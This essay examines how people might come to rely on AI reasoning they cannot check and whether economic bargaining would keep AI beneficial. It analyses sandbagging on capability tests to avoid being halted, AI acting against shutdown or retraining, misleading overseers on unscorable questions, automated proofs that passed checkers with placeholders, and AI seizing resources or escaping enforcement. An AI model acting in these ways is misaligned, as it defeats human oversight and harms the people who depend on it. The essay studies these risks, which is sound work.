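Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people differ by more than twenty years, partly because they are about different events. The forecasts with the earliest dates are about AI research itself. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026), Jack Clark gives about a 30 per cent chance that an AI will build its own successor without human involvement by 2027, and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028.

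In July 2026, the community estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general one. To count as weakly general, an AI must pass a short list of tests, including school mathematics and an old Atari game. The requirements for general AI are more demanding and include a robot that can assemble a model car, so part of the four-year difference reflects the difficulty of physical skills.

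The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much more demanding definition of AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The system must be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, expected it in 2047.

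The later dates may be too late, because the institute itself says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Clark's estimate may be biased, since he helped found a company that sells AI.

None of these people was forecasting when AI will be better than people at everything. A system could build its successor and still be unable to assemble the model car. Even the institute's AGI could be worse at law than the top 10% of lawyers and worse at folding shirts than almost anyone.

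## Relying on reasoning that people cannot check

People can start relying on conclusions they can't check once an AI is better than those who would otherwise do the checking, even if it isn't better than people at everything.

### Trusting an expert

A woman with high blood pressure takes a tablet every morning. She has never read the drug's trials and couldn't judge them if she did. The philosopher John Hardwig named this kind of reliance in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). She has good reason to believe the tablet works because she has good reason to think somebody else has the evidence she lacks. Hardwig thought this was often the rational way to form a belief. Experts also rely on others this way. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone.

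Her trust is reasonable partly because her doctor isn't the only person who understands the drug. A second doctor can question the prescription, and a regulator's statisticians can rerun the analysis of the trials. If an AI designed the drug by reasoning that no person can follow, the doctor and the regulator would depend on the AI just as the patient does. They could still look at its record, test the drug, or ask another AI. But its record is evidence only about the kinds of questions where somebody could check its answers, and a second AI trained on much the same material may make the same mistakes.

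One could argue, in the terms of *Epistemic Dependence*, that none of this is new, since science has always relied on trust. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) discuss a version of this view, on which people need only establish that an AI is reliable before relying on it. They answer that a human expert can explain herself and be held to account, whereas an AI whose output nobody understands leaves a gap in what the whole community understands. The reliability view seems right about when to believe something, because a well-tested instrument can deserve trust even if nobody knows how it works. But some kinds of answer are very hard to test, which makes it hard to establish that an AI is reliable on them.

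### Finding an answer and checking it

Most people would need several minutes with a calculator to find the two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051. Checking that 83 and 97 are the answer takes only one multiplication. The gap between the work of finding factors and the work of checking them grows with the size of the number. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit number called RSA-250, using about as much computing as one processor core would do in 2,700 years. A laptop can multiply the two factors in a fraction of a second. Nobody has to trust the team, because wrong factors would give the wrong product.

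Suppose a government asks an AI how to pay for pensions until 2056. The AI recommends raising the retirement age by two years and investing the savings abroad. Officials can check its arithmetic and population figures, but whether the plan is good depends on thirty years of births, wars and inventions. Waiting would show them how the policy they chose turned out, but not how the alternatives would have. By the time a bad result was clear, most of the money would be gone, and the result could mean either that the AI was wrong or that the country was unlucky.

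The officials could also ask for one-year forecasts and score them. This would help, but a system that predicts next year's inflation very well can still be poor at judging what pensioners will need in 2050. If its goals differed from the government's, it could also be accurate about everything officials could score and mislead them about the rest.

Many questions fall between these two. A drug trial can show that a treatment works even when nobody knows why, but it takes years and measures only the outcomes the researchers thought to measure. A similar test of an early refrigerant would have missed the damage to the ozone layer.

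### Proofs that a computer can check

Before proof assistants such as Lean, a referee could spend months checking a long mathematical proof and still miss a mistake. Now someone can write the theorem and each step of the proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. The reader doesn't have to trust the author, whether that is a mathematician or an AI. In August 2026, according to Quartz (2026), OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least ten years, each with a complete Lean proof.

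The program checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so somebody still has to judge whether that statement matches what people meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose an AI's formal version accidentally defined "prime" to mean "odd". Every even number is the sum of 1 and an odd number, so the proof would take one line and Lean would rightly accept it. A reader who knew only that the proof had passed might think the AI had proved Goldbach's conjecture.

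People would soon notice that mistake, but others are harder to see. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts to formalise a disproof that an OpenAI model found in May. The disproved conjecture, which Paul Erdős made in 1946, was about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In the first attempt, an automated system needed number theory that nobody had yet written in Lean, so it used placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing. Another team completed a formalisation by assuming the two deepest results it needed. That is legitimate because the assumptions are stated openly, but a reader has to know enough number theory to recognise how much they contain.

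A formal proof may also fail to match its accompanying paper. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the paper with the Lean proof and found that they did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Even so, a mathematician reading the paper can't treat the Lean proof as a check on its argument.

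### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems. The company sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, which may each include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

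Many of the results came with Lean proofs, but the exact number is unclear. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives the repository's figure of about 42 per cent of the main results. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* quotes a company representative's estimate that OpenAI released about half the results without full verification. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* counts 300 formalised results. The three sources may be counting different things, but on any of these figures, OpenAI released many proofs that no computer had fully checked.

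The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and that the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The company said its own audit found the problems, although Infobae relays a report that outside experts spotted the error. The three withdrawals, 0.4 per cent of the 722 manuscripts, reflect only what was found in a day, so they are weak evidence of how many errors remain. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain serious mistakes.

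Checking the rest by hand is slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had been formally verified. He warned that mathematicians would need time to accept the results. Another mathematician found even the roughly forty-page list of abstracts overwhelming.

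Even experts can't understand some of the manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved but couldn't understand the paper. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". The mathematician also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its response described at least one of the high-profile results as a serious hallucination. A reader who can't follow the proof can't tell which of the two models is wrong.

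The disproof of Erdős's conjecture had gone much better. On the day OpenAI announced it, nine mathematicians published a companion paper that checked the argument and put it into ordinary mathematical language. Park reports that they had to discuss, simplify and improve the proof before the field could absorb it. Teams of nine for each of the 372 families would have 3,348 places to fill, though one expert could serve on several teams.

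Mathematicians disagree about whether the release was good for their subject. Michael Douglas of Harvard called it the start of a new era. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that a human who had produced the result about the Riemann hypothesis would get "an instant Fields Medal", quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The Association for Human Mathematics, which has about 750 members, urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'*, it called the release a demonstration of power and not of scholarship. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that the group did not endorse the proofs. The group wants AI companies to stop testing advanced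 problems on models that other researchers can't use.

Other mathematicians have started looking in the proofs for ideas they can use. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) collects possible new methods from 38 of the families and uses one to help prove a further theorem. This is some evidence that people can learn from the proofs. However, the work has not yet been independently verified, and some of the methods adapt earlier work that needs clearer credit.

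On 26 October, three weeks after the release, OpenAI announced that its model had also proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundations of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that the company has not published it. A committee of five physicists first wants to be convinced that it is correct. Until it is published, everyone else has to rely on the committee's judgement and OpenAI's.

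### What reliance does to skill

If people are going to check AI's work, some of them have to stay good at doing that work themselves. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four centres in Poland that began using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors, all experienced, continued to do some examinations without AI. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it in the three months afterwards.

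The doctors may have come to rely on the AI and looked less carefully without it, but some of the fall probably came from the workload or the patients. Nobody assigned doctors at random to work with or without AI, and other things changed at the same time. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Detection in the examinations with AI was 25.3 per cent, also below the earlier figure, although AI usually raises detection in trials.

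Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the version with hints by 127 per cent. When the students then took an exam without any help, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, and they didn't realise that they had learned less. Those who had used the version with hints did about as well as the students without AI.

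Adults learning a new skill show a similar effect. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50 per cent and the group without it 67 per cent. The AI group had finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's program.

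These last two studies measured what people learned in a session or a few sessions, so they can't show how much skill a profession would lose over twenty years. They do show that the damage depends on how people use the AI. The tutor version did no measurable harm. Go professionals improved after superhuman programs appeared, but they studied with the programs and then played without them. People seem to lose a skill, or fail to gain it, when the AI does the task for them.

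Even people who have the skill to check an AI's answer may not use it once they have seen that answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced readers rated about 82 per cent of scans correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only about 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced got about 20 per cent right when the suggestion was wrong. The most experienced group had only five readers, but the drop is very large. If a hospital has a doctor confirm every AI diagnosis, the doctor's judgement may be much less independent than the hospital assumes.

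Fewer people may also train to check AI's work. Jeannot (2026) argues in *The Industrialization of Research* that if an AI does in hours what takes a PhD student three years, institutions will have a reason to hire fewer students. Output would rise at first, and the shortage of people able to correct the AI would appear later. According to Tom's Hardware, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University told Business Insider that OpenAI's release had wiped out the research programmes of many early-career mathematicians. If they leave the field, fewer people will be able to understand the next release.

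### Why being convinced becomes weaker evidence

When people can't check a conclusion, they often ask for an explanation and see whether it convinces them. The more easily the explainer could have convinced them of something false, the less a convincing explanation supports the conclusion.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. An ordinary adviser arguing for it would convince a listener 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 20 per cent if it is false. If she is convinced, the chance that the claim is true is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80 per cent. A much more persuasive adviser might convince her 95 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 90 per cent if it is false. The chance is then 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 per cent, so her conviction is almost no evidence that the claim is true, though she may feel just as sure as she would with the ordinary adviser.

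In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The paper is a preprint, and the donations don't show whether people came to believe anything false. An AI could be more persuasive because it has better evidence and explains it more clearly. Being convinced by it would then be no weaker evidence that a claim is true than being convinced by a person. But in an earlier experiment with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made AI more persuasive about politics also tended to make its claims less accurate.

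A well-written document has the same weakness. Companies in dangerous industries write safety cases, which set out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that it no longer is, because an AI can write a coherent case that nobody at the company understands. They propose testing the person who makes the safety decision, who would have to explain the argument, predict what the system will do in new circumstances and say which parts she doesn't grasp. They designed such tests for an imaginary robotics company but haven't yet given them to anyone.

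Park proposes making AI systems state their most important claims in a form that a computer can check. That would help wherever the claims can be made precise. With a formal proof, the pensions minister would know that her plan balances if birth rates stay above a certain level, but she would still have to judge whether they will.

### Should science still aim at human understanding?

Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. People would use its vaccines, and Heidari and Mohseni think they should. But nobody could say why a vaccine worked, or carry on if the oracle disappeared. Heidari and Mohseni argue that science would then have failed at one of its essential aims, which is for people to understand the world collectively and pass that understanding on.

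They give three reasons for this aim. They think understanding is valuable in itself. It also lets a society notice and correct failures, including those of the AI systems it depends on. And a society can't really decide together about things that none of its members can explain or dispute. The second reason would matter less if people could independently confirm that an AI was reliable and aligned, but the other two would still apply.

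Their main practical proposal is to distinguish verified findings from understood ones. A Lean proof that nobody can explain would count as verified, and would become understood when mathematicians could explain its main ideas, criticise it and use its methods on new problems. They compare such a proof with that of the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in the 1970s by using a computer to check more cases than anyone could read. Mathematicians came to accept that proof partly because people had designed the strategy and understood the program, whereas an AI's proof may have no strategy that anyone understands.

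Papers would have to state whether anyone can explain an AI's result, and funders would pay people to study the results that would do the most damage if wrong. Heidari and Mohseni would let researchers use AI as long as the community could still understand and challenge the work without it. Their own paper is an example, since they disclose that Claude suggested the wording of their central definition and presumably think they can defend it.

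The strongest reply is that people will die while scientists try to understand the AI's reasoning. If a treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, waiting two years for an explanation would lead to 20,000 avoidable deaths. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that science has to become much more productive to deal with cancer, pandemics and climate change, and that AI is the only feasible way to achieve this.

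Heidari and Mohseni agree that patients shouldn't have to wait until people understand a treatment. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding it, and still prescribe lithium that way. A treatment that has passed its trials could be used with the label "verified but not yet understood". In an extreme emergency, Heidari and Mohseni would even let AI do the research without human understanding, provided the public's representatives agreed to it openly and scientists studied the results afterwards.

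This answers the objection about delay but not the one about money, as they concede. Money spent explaining a drug that already works could have funded the search for another, and that search will often save more lives over the next few years. The case for explanation depends on two benefits whose size nobody has measured: catching harms that a trial is too short or too narrow to detect, and keeping enough people who could find out what had gone wrong.

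The reply is also weaker outside medicine, because it assumes that people can test whether a result works. The government with the pension plan can't run a thirty-year trial before adopting it. If none of its officials can explain why the plan should succeed, they have little basis for judging it beyond the AI's record on easier questions and how convincing the AI sounds.

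## Whether trade would keep the relationship good for both sides

A government that can't judge a pension plan designed by an AI might still be safe relying on the AI if it needed the country's workers and would lose by impoverishing them. Butler hoped for something similar when he predicted that machines would treat people kindly because people fed and repaired them. The economic version of this hope is that people and AI will keep trading, since two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

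### Work for people beside a better AI

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith imagines an AI that, with a certain amount of computing power, could produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 an hour. To complete the example, suppose she could produce $20 an hour as an engineer. Together they produce $1,020 an hour if the AI practices medicine and she does the engineering, but $2,200 if they swap jobs. The AI is five times as good as she is at medicine but a hundred times as good at engineering, so it should leave the medicine to her. Economists say she has a comparative advantage in medicine, because she gives up less than the AI does by spending an hour on it.

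This works only if AI is scarce. An AI can copy itself, but each copy needs chips to run on, and the supply of chips is limited at any time. Smith argues that the owners of computing power will therefore use it for the most valuable work and pay people, who don't need chips, to do the rest. They might pay very well, since a society made rich by AI would readily spend $2,000 on a doctor's appointment. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had claimed only that this was possible.

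Comparative advantage means that people would have useful work to do, but not that the work would pay enough to live on. Suppose a person makes 1 unit of something an hour, and an AI that costs $2 an hour makes 100. The AI makes each unit for 2 cents, so nobody will pay the person more than 2 cents for an hour's work. Mohseni cites the economist Pascual Restrepo's general result that once AI can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing that replaces human work.

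Smith would answer that an hour of AI won't stay at $2, because a richer society finds more valuable uses for computing power, which raises its price no matter how much of it there is. If the price reached $2,000 an hour, the person could earn up to $20. But anyone who could still supply an hour of AI for $2 would then make a huge profit, so companies would keep building data centres until the price fell, unless something stopped them. Smith points out that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. That makes it harder to build more, but the price of a calculation has fallen enormously over the decades that factory costs have been rising, because each factory's chips could do so much more.

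A wage of two cents an hour wouldn't necessarily make a person poor. It would buy one unit, as much as she could make in an hour by herself, and she would be no worse off if everything else she needed had become equally cheap. Land and energy might not become that cheap, because AI needs them too. Smith considers this the real danger. If more energy always meant more AI, the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford food. He compares this with the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and sometimes leaves households short. He expects governments to prevent the worst by taxing AI's owners or limiting what data centres use, but people would then be relying on the law rather than trade to protect them.

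Whether an AI gains more from trading with people or from taking their resources can depend on which resource is scarce. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it gains by having people maintain its servers, because that frees its chips for finding primes. It might give them the formula for a vaccine in return. If it is short of energy, and can do the maintenance with less energy than people need, it has an incentive to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". A human body runs on about 100 watts, so people might need less energy than the AI for some jobs, although growing their food and heating their homes takes far more.

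Working horses lost this kind of competition. According to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*, the number of horses, ponies and mules in the United States peaked at more than 25 million in 1920, three years after Ford made its first tractor, and had halved by 1940. The country had about ten million horses in 2007, according to Kilby's *The demographics of the U.S. equine population*, but people now keep them largely for entertainment. Horses were still better at pulling things than at anything else, but their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. In Smith's view, the main problem was the city land that stables took up and the time people spent on horses, both of which had become more valuable for other things, rather than feed, which had become cheaper. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no "iron law of economics" makes the number of jobs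 match the number of people who want one.

Unlike the horses that cars replaced, people can vote and own property, including shares in AI companies that could provide them with an income. Whether these advantages would be enough depends on what people could get in a bargain with AI.

### A bargain that leaves people worse off

Suppose a fishing village catches 100 fish a day. A company's trawlers then take so many that the villagers can now catch only 40. The company offers them 50 fish a day to mend its nets, and they accept. The deal leaves both sides better off than no deal, but the villagers had twice as many fish before the trawlers came. The villagers' no-interaction baseline, how well off they would be if the company didn't exist, is 100 fish a day. Their disagreement point, how well off they would be if bargaining failed, is 40.

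Mohseni uses a bargaining model to apply this distinction to people and AI. He asks whether a peaceful agreement would leave people better off than they were before AI, whereas many earlier writers had asked whether the two sides would fight. In his model, people and AI divide one unit of resources, and people get a share x.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| s | How productive resources are in human hands, compared with 1 before AI | 5 |
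| x_h | The share that makes people as well off as before AI | 0.2 |
| x̄ | The share that keeps human labour and institutions working | 0.05 |
| θ | The AI's independence: the fraction of its productivity it keeps without human support | From 0 to 1 |
| κ | The AI's capability: how much it achieves towards its goal with each unit of resources | 1, 10 or 100 |

Human well-being is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the human share of resources and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Well-being rises with the share, but each equal increase adds less. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their well-being was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If AI raises s to 5, a share of 0.2 restores that level, because 5 × 0.2 = 1.

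Now suppose the AI gives no weight to human interests. If people get at least x̄, it achieves κ(1 − x). If it keeps everything and does without them, it achieves κθ. It therefore gains from an agreement only if 1 − x is greater than θ, which means that people's share has to be below 1 − θ. To be better off than before AI, people need more than x_h, and they have to get at least x̄ to be of any use. A share that is good for both sides exists only if

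θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

In the example, both sides can gain only if the AI's independence, θ, is below 0.8. If θ is 0.5, any human share between 0.2 and 0.5 leaves both sides better off. If θ is 0.9, the AI will give up at most 0.1, which leaves people at 0.39, well below their baseline. Capability cancels out of the condition because it raises what the AI achieves with and without human help in the same proportion.

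The condition also shows that the argument about comparative advantage is incomplete. Any contribution from people puts θ below 1, but they have to contribute more than they need, which here is a fifth of all resources.

Even when a good share exists, people may not get it. Suppose an AI can do nothing without people (θ = 0), and a breakdown in bargaining would leave people with half the well-being they had before AI. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it will offer people just enough to make them no worse off than if they refused. They end up with about 0.076 of the resources and a well-being of 0.32, half their baseline. Competing AI systems would bid up the human share, but never above 1 − θ.

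Mohseni also ran the model with 16,384 combinations of values. A share good for both sides existed in 62.3 per cent of them, but a completely uncaring AI agreed to such a share in only 36.8 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities.

People have a second kind of leverage if they can damage the AI's work. Suppose they could destroy a quarter of what a fully independent AI produces. The AI would then rather give them a share of up to 0.25 than fight, and they need only 0.2. That might keep people safe, but the relationship wouldn't be a mutualism, because the AI would be better off if people didn't exist.

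### How much an AI would have to care

Once an AI is fully independent and people can't hurt it, it will leave them as well off as before only if its goals give their interests some weight. Mohseni writes this weight as α, so that the AI values its own goal at 1 − α and human well-being at α. An AI with all the bargaining power gives people a little more only while the extra human well-being, weighted by α, is worth more to it than the output it gives up, weighted by 1 − α. At the share that restores people's baseline, an extra unit of resources adds to human well-being at a rate of s/e. So α has to be greater than

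κ/(κ + s/e).

With s at 5, this is about 0.35 for a capability of 1, 0.84 for 10 and 0.98 for 100. Weaker bargaining power doesn't make up for a low α. For a capability of 100, α has to be above about 0.97 however the two sides bargain, because an AI with a lower α would rather do without people.

In any fixed units, the requirement approaches 1 as capability grows, but the specific numbers mean little because they depend on the units chosen. If we measured human well-being from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, the requirement at a capability of 100 would fall from 0.98 to 0.35, even though nothing about the AI had changed.

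The requirement keeps rising only if resources become more productive for the AI much faster than for people. If s grows in step with κ, the requirement stays at 0.35. By the time capability reaches 100, s is 500 and people need only 0.2 per cent of the resources to be as well off as before. The requirement also stops rising if the AI can satisfy its goal, for example by running a certain number of factories. Mohseni's conclusion that alignment would have to be nearly perfect therefore depends on AI goals being insatiable.

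### Cheap to keep, or not worth harming

One reason for optimism is that growth could make people very cheap to support. If the economy grew a thousandfold, a thousandth of it might keep everyone as comfortable as they are now. Mohseni replies that an AI that doesn't care about people would still have no reason to support them, since it could use even that thousandth for its own goal. People don't leave sugar out for ants just because sugar is cheap. But a low cost makes a large difference if the AI cares about people a little, as the constant requirement of 0.35 shows. It's uncertain how far the cost could fall, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

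Matthew Barnett (2024) argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that an AI with legal ways to pursue its goals would have less reason to deceive people or rebel. In the discussion below the piece, he adds that an AI that had surpassed people could harm them more easily but would have less reason to. He compares people in that position to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in the way of anyone else's plans. Nobody needs to fight them over their policies, as someone might if they ran the world's major governments.

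Mohseni accepts this for an AI that can get what it wants without taking anything people have. People's disagreement point would then equal their baseline, so they would lose nothing by failing to agree. But an AI could make people poorer without hostility, by outbidding them for land and energy. Hunter-gatherers have suffered mainly from people who wanted their land, not from people who feared them. Around 2000, Botswana's government moved out most of the San people living in the Central Kalahari Game Reserve, where their families had hunted for generations. They got some protection in 2006, when the High Court ruled that the government had wrongly deprived them of their land.

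Barnett also thinks that even if AI systems extorted concessions from people, people would end up better off than if AI had never existed, because the economy would create more value overall. That doesn't follow, because the total can grow while people end up with less. The trawlers may catch far more fish than the village ever did, but the villagers still have half of what they had.

People may want to be able to correct an AI as well as live comfortably beside it. When Mohseni adds this to the model, some alignment is necessary even if the AI's goals are easy to satisfy, and the AI has to care more about people to accept more effective control. Suppose people value control as much as consumption, and the AI has otherwise fully achieved its goal. If people would use full control to change that goal half the time, the AI will accept that control only if α is at least 0.5. If they would always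 change it, α has to be at least 0.67.

### Whether law could take the place of leverage

Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people could live among AI systems as retired people live now, on what they own, although nobody needs their work any more. As Mohseni describes Hanson's view, everyone accepting the same law matters more than AI sharing human values. AI systems that traded with one another might well want secure property, and taking people's property could make their own less secure.

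That would make robbing people less worthwhile, but it might not prevent it. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant, because they couldn't recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. Trade suffered, but the king and the nobility could do little to stop the Inquisition.

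Salib and Goldstein propose protecting people by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A company can now shut down or retrain an AI whose goals it dislikes, so the AI has a reason to attack first, and people have a reason to attack before it does. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

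A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Courts could enforce small contracts, though, such as one for an AI to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, more than an attack would be. Each side then has a reason to keep the other able to trade.

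Peace is more fragile in this model than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They leave out people's usual tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if the first trade is worth 3 and each one after it is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series adds up to only 3/0.001, or 3,000, which is less than attacking yields. The discount on each trade might be much smaller, since there could be billions of trades a year. Attacking also remains the best response to an expected attack, since it yields 1,000 instead of nothing. So legal rights make peace possible, but each side still has to trust the other to keep it.

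Salib and Goldstein acknowledge a more basic limit to their proposal. They restrict it to AI systems of moderate power and say that the strongest "may simply not need anything from humans". If people had nothing left to sell, the reason to attack would return. In Mohseni's terms, the gains from trade disappear as θ approaches 1, so contracts and property would protect people best while they still had other leverage.

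Someone would also have to enforce the law. A critic in the discussion of Barnett's essay observes that laws work partly because nearly everyone, including police officers and judges, wants to follow the prevailing norms, and he doubts that laws would work where almost nobody did. Barnett replies that people learned to respect property because it benefited them, and that AI systems would learn it for the same reason. Both are probably right about people, who mostly follow rules out of habit and sometimes break them when they can get away with it. Another commenter points out that companies pursue profit fairly ruthlessly and still mostly obey the law. But companies are policed by governments stronger than they are. If nothing but an AI were strong enough to police other AI systems, people's safety would depend on whether that AI cared about them.

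### Stopping while people still can

People could also halt AI development while they still have the leverage to do so. In a two-period version of Mohseni's model, they can stop after the first period and keep their current terms. They will stop if they expect worse terms later, even when continuing could have benefited both sides. The AI could prevent this by promising better terms, but it might later be clever enough to escape whatever was meant to enforce the promise.

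In one example, Mohseni assumed the AI's capability would rise from 2 to 100, and varied how independent it would become and how much bargaining power it would have. When the AI gave no weight to human interests (α = 0), people stopped wastefully in 65 per cent of cases. At an α of 0.8 they did so in 86 per cent, because the AI was so generous in the first period that people had more to lose by continuing. Wasteful stops disappeared only at an α of about 0.998.

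To stop in time, people have to know how capable the AI is. An AI that expected them to halt it for being too capable would have a reason to do badly on purpose when they tested its abilities. Any AI that wanted to keep running would have this reason, even one that cared about people, so hiding its abilities wouldn't show that it was hostile. Mohseni concludes that a decision to halt shouldn't depend on capability alone, since that would reward every capable AI for hiding what it can do.

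### Who would have the leverage

People could lose influence even if AI never developed goals of its own. A government that depends on income tax has to worry about strikes and emigration. If taxes on a few AI companies paid for nearly everything, and machines did most of the work, the government could ignore a strike. Jan Kulveit and colleagues made this argument in *Gradual disempowerment* (2025). According to Mohseni, they hold that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought, and that automation would remove this reason.

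Oil is a partial precedent, because states that can live on oil revenue need little from their taxpayers and tend to be less accountable to them. Yet Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast one of the reasons for them. However, Norway's government still needed its citizens as soldiers, teachers and officials, and advanced AI might replace them in those roles too.

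Even while AI depends on people, most of them may have no leverage. Suppose AI needs a mineral and two countries have identical mines. If one asks a high price, the AI's owners can buy from the other, so the countries undercut each other until neither is better off than if it had sold nothing. They could avoid this by selling jointly, as workers do when they form a union. A supplier with no competitors has much more leverage. For years, the Dutch company ASML has been the only seller of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A nurse in Rotterdam has no such power over the AI industry, though she may benefit if her government taxes ASML.

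In Mohseni's example, the 5 per cent of the population who control what an AI needs stay above their baseline without any alignment until the AI's independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment (α) of 0.81 to stay above theirs when independence is only 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. Mohseni assumed that the majority would bargain less effectively and lose more if talks failed. When he gave them the same strengths as the 5 per cent, they needed no alignment at an independence of 0.5. Human control of chips might therefore give people leverage over AI but still leave most of them dependent on whoever controls the chips.

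### What the model assumes

The model shows what follows if AI outgrows its need for people, but not that this will happen. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that a more capable AI needs people less, loses relatively less from any damage they do, and has more bargaining power, and that people would lose more if bargaining failed. He also assumes that the value it gets from extra resources grows without limit compared with their value to people, though only the conclusion about nearly perfect alignment needs this assumption. For most of its results, the model also treats people and AI as two single parties. It uses a standard formula to predict how they would divide the gains, but the condition on θ does not depend on that formula.

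The assumption about damage is the least convincing. A fixed amount of damage matters less to an AI that produces more, but switching off a quarter of its data centres cuts its output by about a quarter, however capable it is. People would lose this leverage only if the AI became better at protecting its data centres or at running them somewhere people couldn't reach.

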